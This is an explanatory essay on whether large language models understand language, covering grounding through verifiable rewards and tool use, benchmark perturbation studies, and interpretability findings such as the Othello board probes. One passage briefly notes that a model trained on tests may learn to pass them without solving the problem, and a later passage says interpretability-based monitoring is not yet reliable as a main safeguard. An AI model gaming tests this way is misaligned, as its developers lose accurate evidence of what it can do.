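Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the dependence on approval. When a program runs a model's code on a set of tests, the result depends on what the code does. Bender and Koller's Java example left out this kind of feedback. They define a program's meaning as its outputs for given inputs, and a model trained on test results learns from that relation, so by their own definition it can learn at least some of what programs mean. In their reply about tests on GitHub, they pointed out that a developer would have to build in a way of recognising and interpreting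 the tests, which RLVR developers do.

Agents that use tools have a richer connection to things outside language. Suppose an agent has to delete a file called draft.txt and earns a reward if the file is gone. It issues a command, then lists the folder to check whether the name is still there. The name refers to a particular stored file, the agent can be wrong about whether that file still exists, and training strengthens the internal states that help it get this right. Both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions seem to hold. Bender and Koller count computer file systems among the things outside language that people can talk about.

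Although the folder listing is also text, it depends on the state of the computer and on what the agent has just done to it. The octopus could only listen to other people's messages. If it could pull a lever on the island and receive a report of what moved, it could start to test its guesses about which words go with which things. People also learn about the world through signals, from their eyes and ears, so receiving signals as text doesn't by itself rule out contact with the world.

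However, this contact extends only to what the checking program measures. If a model learns to pass the tests without solving the problem, its internal states track the tests. In mathematics, the program may only compare a number with a stored answer, and if the stored answer is wrong, the model learns the wrong number. An agent that trains in a simulated shop learns about simulated orders. These tasks don't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, so a model's words for files and loops could be well grounded while its words for fruit still depended entirely on what people had written.

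Robots could give a model more contact with the world, but adding a camera or a body isn't enough by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model which only matches pictures to captions connects one representation to another, and that a language model gains nothing by giving instructions to a separate program that moves a robot. In a post on the philosophy website Brains Blog, they see more promise in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training selects internal states because they help a robot act successfully. They also ask whether the meaning in an agent that combines a model with memory and tools would belong to the model, a planning component or the whole system while it is running.

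### From reference to understanding

One reader of that post objects that a thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature, and nobody thinks a thermometer understands heat. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats contact with the world as sufficient for understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't. They say explicitly that a system can have internal states about the world without understanding language or having a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks how much having such states matters in that case. Having them removes one reason for denying that models understand, the claim that their words can't be about anything, but gives little reason to believe that they do.

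Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define understanding differently, as grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three levels: recognising the same thing under different descriptions, keeping track of facts about it, and finding a principle that unites many facts. A thermometer reaches none of these levels, but a model might reach one in arithmetic and another in geography, while relying on memorised phrases elsewhere. Keller and Eisenmann also treat understanding as a matter of degree. They add that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing, since evolution selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that form social bonds.

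That comparison is an answer to people who dismiss models as mere next-word predictors, but not to Bender and Koller, who object to what the training data lack rather than to the simplicity of the objective. Someone who defines understanding as recovering a speaker's intention can accept that a model has all three of Beckmann and Queloz's levels and still deny that it understands. Beckmann and Queloz's definition has the practical advantage that researchers can look for each level in a model's behaviour and internal workings.

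## Whether better performance is evidence of understanding

A high score is evidence of understanding only if someone who didn't understand the subject would have failed the test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam can meet this condition for people. People misunderstand most concepts in only a few ways, and examiners choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings. For example, someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. The same exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

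### Other explanations for a high score

A model might have memorised the questions. It might rely on surface cues, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. Or its developer might have trained it so heavily on one type of test that its skill doesn't extend to anything else. These explanations predict different results when the test changes:

| Explanation for the score | New names and numbers | An irrelevant detail | Another use of the same idea |
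|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Surface cues | Little change | Score falls | Score falls |
| Training on the test's type | Little change | Little change, if training included such details | Score falls |
| Understanding | Little change | Little change | Little change |

A changed test may also be harder for unrelated reasons. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over whether models can track other people's beliefs. In one task, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to work out what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed such tasks but often failed altered versions, for example when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn, so it seemed to be recognising a familiar puzzle. But later researchers found that many errors disappeared once the text explained what a transparent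 bag lets people see, so part of the problem was that the model lacked this knowledge.

The same ambiguity affects whole benchmarks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) notes that models often score lower on newer benchmarks, either because the newer questions are harder or because training on the old questions had inflated the earlier scores.

### School mathematics with altered questions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tried to change test questions without making them harder. They turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical new set, as they would if they had memorised some of the originals, but the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than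 changing the names.

Irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this cut the accuracy of one small model by more than 65%. Models generally still struggled when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

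The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, four of those eight changes were no longer significant. Since every model answered the same 100 original questions, scores may have fallen across models partly because the original questions had easier arithmetic. However, a drop that isn't significant may still be real. Długosz and colleagues tested no recent models and did not repeat the experiment with irrelevant details.

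*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points for GPT-5, 2.2 for o3 and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then changed the story as well but kept the calculation, for example by replacing a spreading disease with a spreading rumour. This left GPT-5's accuracy 7.6 points below its original level, down from 97% to about 89%. The drop exaggerates the weakness, because the selection process favoured questions on which three older models disagreed. Since GPT-5 still answered most of the changed questions correctly, memorised questions can't explain most of its score.

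Irrelevant details remained a problem for longer. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two of them to math problems in Bangla lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while one small non-reasoning model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Longer reasoning evidently helps models ignore irrelevant details, but it didn't fully solve the problem for the models tested. These models are all much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, and Bangla is less common than English in training text.

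### Puzzles that grow longer

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could gradually lengthen. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and giving them the solution method hardly helped.

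Critics replied that a model could understand the method and still fail to write out its result. The models had to list every move, and the longest lists ran into limits on output length. Even without such limits, a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete a list of 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. When one critic, Alex Lawsen, asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they wrote one. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution, so no model could have solved them.

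One of Apple's findings survives these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable 11-move river-crossing puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so training on familiar types of puzzle could explain the difference. But river crossings also require more trial and error, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

### Defining an idea and using it

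Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they could define. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and asked seven models to define each one and to recognise, produce and edit examples of it. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. They also misjudged about 27% of examples in yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50% wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

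The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the story about Prince Potemkin. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, so stating a definition is a weak test even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test that also required several correct classifications, but passing it made later success only modestly more likely. A more serious weakness is that no people took the test, so the claim that people wouldn't make these mistakes depends on the researchers' judgement of examples.

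The study also measured the models' consistency by later asking them whether examples they had written were genuine. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03. Despite its consistency, R1 failed about as often as the other models when asked to use the concepts.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test on newer models, using rules instead of existing concepts. They took 400 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to use each rule in five other ways:

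- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs follow it
- invent a pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

The five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the standard tasks, but passed all five other uses on only 21% to 58%. Part of this gap arises because a model has to pass every use. A model that passed each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five 44% of the time. The models passed all five more often than independence would predict, so success in one use was correlated with success in the others.

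Ordinary unreliability also accounts for many failures. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had already passed every use. They found a failure in 25.5% of trials when they tried five different uses, and in 20.2% when they tried the same use five times. Only the difference of about five points looks like a gap between knowing a rule in one form and knowing it in another.

Models also contradicted rules that they had programmed correctly. When the program was right but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, since a program that passed the tests can agree with a wrong answer only if it has a flaw that the test examples missed. But the result rules out the explanation that the models were consistently following a mistaken rule, as someone who thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables would.

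On 50 newly invented tasks, the models passed all five uses 1% to 8% of the time. But they wrote a correct program for at most 25% of these tasks, so in most cases they probably hadn't found the rule, or at least couldn't state it, which is a failure to learn rather than an illusion of understanding. The researchers generally used low reasoning settings to save money. They also kept a new task if one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and they did not measure how well people do on the five uses.

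### New games and open problems

The best behavioural evidence for understanding comes from tasks whose answers a model can't have memorised. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all the games at launch, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two articles by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra reached 100%.

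The starting score supports the sceptics, because models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 by then, yet this skill hardly helped them in an interactive format. The later rise is harder for sceptics to explain. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but each game has its own rules, so memorising other games would not be enough. The training must at least have taught the models a method of discovering rules that works across many games. Release-day scores on the next unfamiliar format, before developers can prepare for it, will give a clearer indication of whether the method works beyond such games.

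Proofs of open problems rule out memorised answers more completely, because no answer existed. They also rule out persuasive nonsense if a program has checked every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and a version for the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's view that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is good evidence that the model did not merely reassemble known arguments, because Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years.

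A model that finds long proofs must be good at choosing promising steps, because there are too many possibilities to search blindly. With ten possible steps at each of 100 points, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. If the results came mainly from search, we would also expect many of them to be counterexamples, where a single case settles the problem. But djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

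Such a proof would be enough to show that a person understood the subject. It shows that a model grasps how the ideas in that argument fit together, but the model may still fail easier questions about the same ideas. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved or made progress on only 372 of about 4,000 problems. These successes show what the model can do at its best, while altered school problems measure how reliably a model solves easy ones.

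### Three levels of understanding inside a network

Behaviour alone can't show how a model reaches its answers, so researchers also examine its internal activity. Beckmann and Queloz link each of their three levels of understanding to a kind of internal organisation.

At the first level, *conceptual understanding*, one internal pattern stands for the same thing under many descriptions. Anthropic found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model received a picture of the bridge, or text in any of several languages that named or described it. Other bridges activated it only weakly. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the pattern influenced what the model wrote as well as responding to mentions of the bridge.

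The second level, *state-of-the-world understanding*, means connecting things into facts and keeping those facts up to date. Li and colleagues (2022) studied it with the board game Othello. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They left out every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still chose legal moves in those games.

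They then trained *probes*, small programs that predict a property from a network's internal activity. The best probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error of 1.7%. These probes were complex enough that they might have worked out the board themselves, but Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with much simpler ones, which classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When each team altered the internal board, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the internal board to choose its moves.

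Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, found something similar in a model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran, but not the steps in between. Probes could still recover the robot's intermediate positions, and they became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs. To test whether the probes were working out the positions themselves, the researchers trained other probes to predict where the robot would have gone if some instructions had different meanings, and these were less accurate. The grids before and after each run are the kind of partial grounding that Bender and Koller concede, so the result doesn't refute their argument about Java.

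At the third level, *principled understanding*, a network replaces many separate facts with one rule that produces them. Researchers trained a small network on addition that starts again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The network first memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

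The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle divided into 113 steps. On this circle, 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The network did the calculation on five circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, because a single circle did not separate neighbouring answers clearly enough.

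The Othello and robot models learned only by predicting the next token. This shows that, even without human feedback or reinforcement learning, a network can learn to keep track of a situation that its training text never describes. It supports the view that pretraining can supply much of what later looks like understanding, at least in small, rule-governed worlds.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

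Good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always suggested turns that were possible. If they had learned the map, they would have predicted the same possible continuations after different routes to the same junction, but they often predicted different ones. The map the researchers reconstructed from one model's predictions contained impossible streets, some of them running over others. When the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

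*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested whether a model trained on the movements of planets had learned Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted orbits well. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the forces between bodies, which should have been easy if it had learned the law. Its force predictions didn't follow the law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

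These failures are compatible with the Othello result. A network learns whatever helps on its training data, and common taxi routes may not require an accurate map of the whole city. The Othello network also seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules were enough. These are all small models trained for one purpose, so the results don't directly show what Claude or GPT has learned.

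Larger models seem to combine good methods with crude ones. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by running several methods at once. One produced an estimate of around 92, while others computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. Crude methods can also override good ones. Researchers found a part of one model that processed logical arguments correctly, but the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations". This mixture could explain why a model can write the right rule as a program and then contradict it.

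The behavioural results also fit into the three levels:

| Level | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge | Correct definitions followed by wrong examples |
| State of the world | The Othello board; the robot's position | The impossible map of New York; errors about the transparent bag |
| Principled | Addition on a circle; ARC-AGI-3; proofs of open problems | Orbits without a law of gravity; subtracted kiwis; contradictory uses of ARC rules |

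ARC-AGI-3 belongs at the third level because the model has to find a new rule while it is playing. Beckmann and Queloz call this *fluid* understanding, as opposed to *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed in the network. They wrote that models were much weaker at the fluid kind, but the November 2026 scores suggest that this assessment is out of date for simple games.

### Limits of looking inside

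The evidence from frontier models is less reliable than that from small networks. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates overlapping activity into simpler parts. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this method can detect statistical artefacts, and they cite work that found apparently interpretable parts in networks with random parameters. Researchers can reduce this risk by changing a pattern and observing the output, as Anthropic did, but doing this for every pattern in a large model would be impractical.

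In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult to produce (Lindsey, December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are working better. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So researchers can't yet establish whether a model that proves a famous conjecture uses one coherent set of ideas or a large collection of partial methods that happen to work together.

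### A test that could divide the two sides

If understanding means grasping how things are connected, models have some of it at all three levels. There is weaker evidence that any model understands as evenly as a competent person, who can usually define an idea, recognise it and use it. The strongest evidence against such evenness comes from tests that used older models or low reasoning settings, so it may underestimate the models of late 2026. None of these experiments can settle whether a model understands in Searle's sense or means anything by its words. False-belief tests come closer to measuring whether a model recovers a speaker's intention, but following a story about someone's beliefs is easier than working out what a real person means.

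A better version of the PotARCin test could distinguish coherent understanding from a collection of separate skills. Researchers would invent rules after a model's training had ended, let the model reason for as long as it needed, and give the same questions to people. Suppose a model passes each of the five uses of a rule 80% of the time. It will pass all five for 80% of the rules if it either grasps a rule fully or misses it, but for only 33% if the five successes are independent. Random slips would lower the first figure, so researchers would have to repeat each kind of question and compare the model's slips with people's.

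Researchers could then look for the model's internal representation of a rule and change it, as the Othello researchers did with their model's representation of the board. If the model has one shared representation of the rule, its program, judgements and invented examples should all change to fit the new rule. If it relies on separate skills, some of these outputs should stay the same. With current tools, this experiment would be more practical on a small open model than on the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture.
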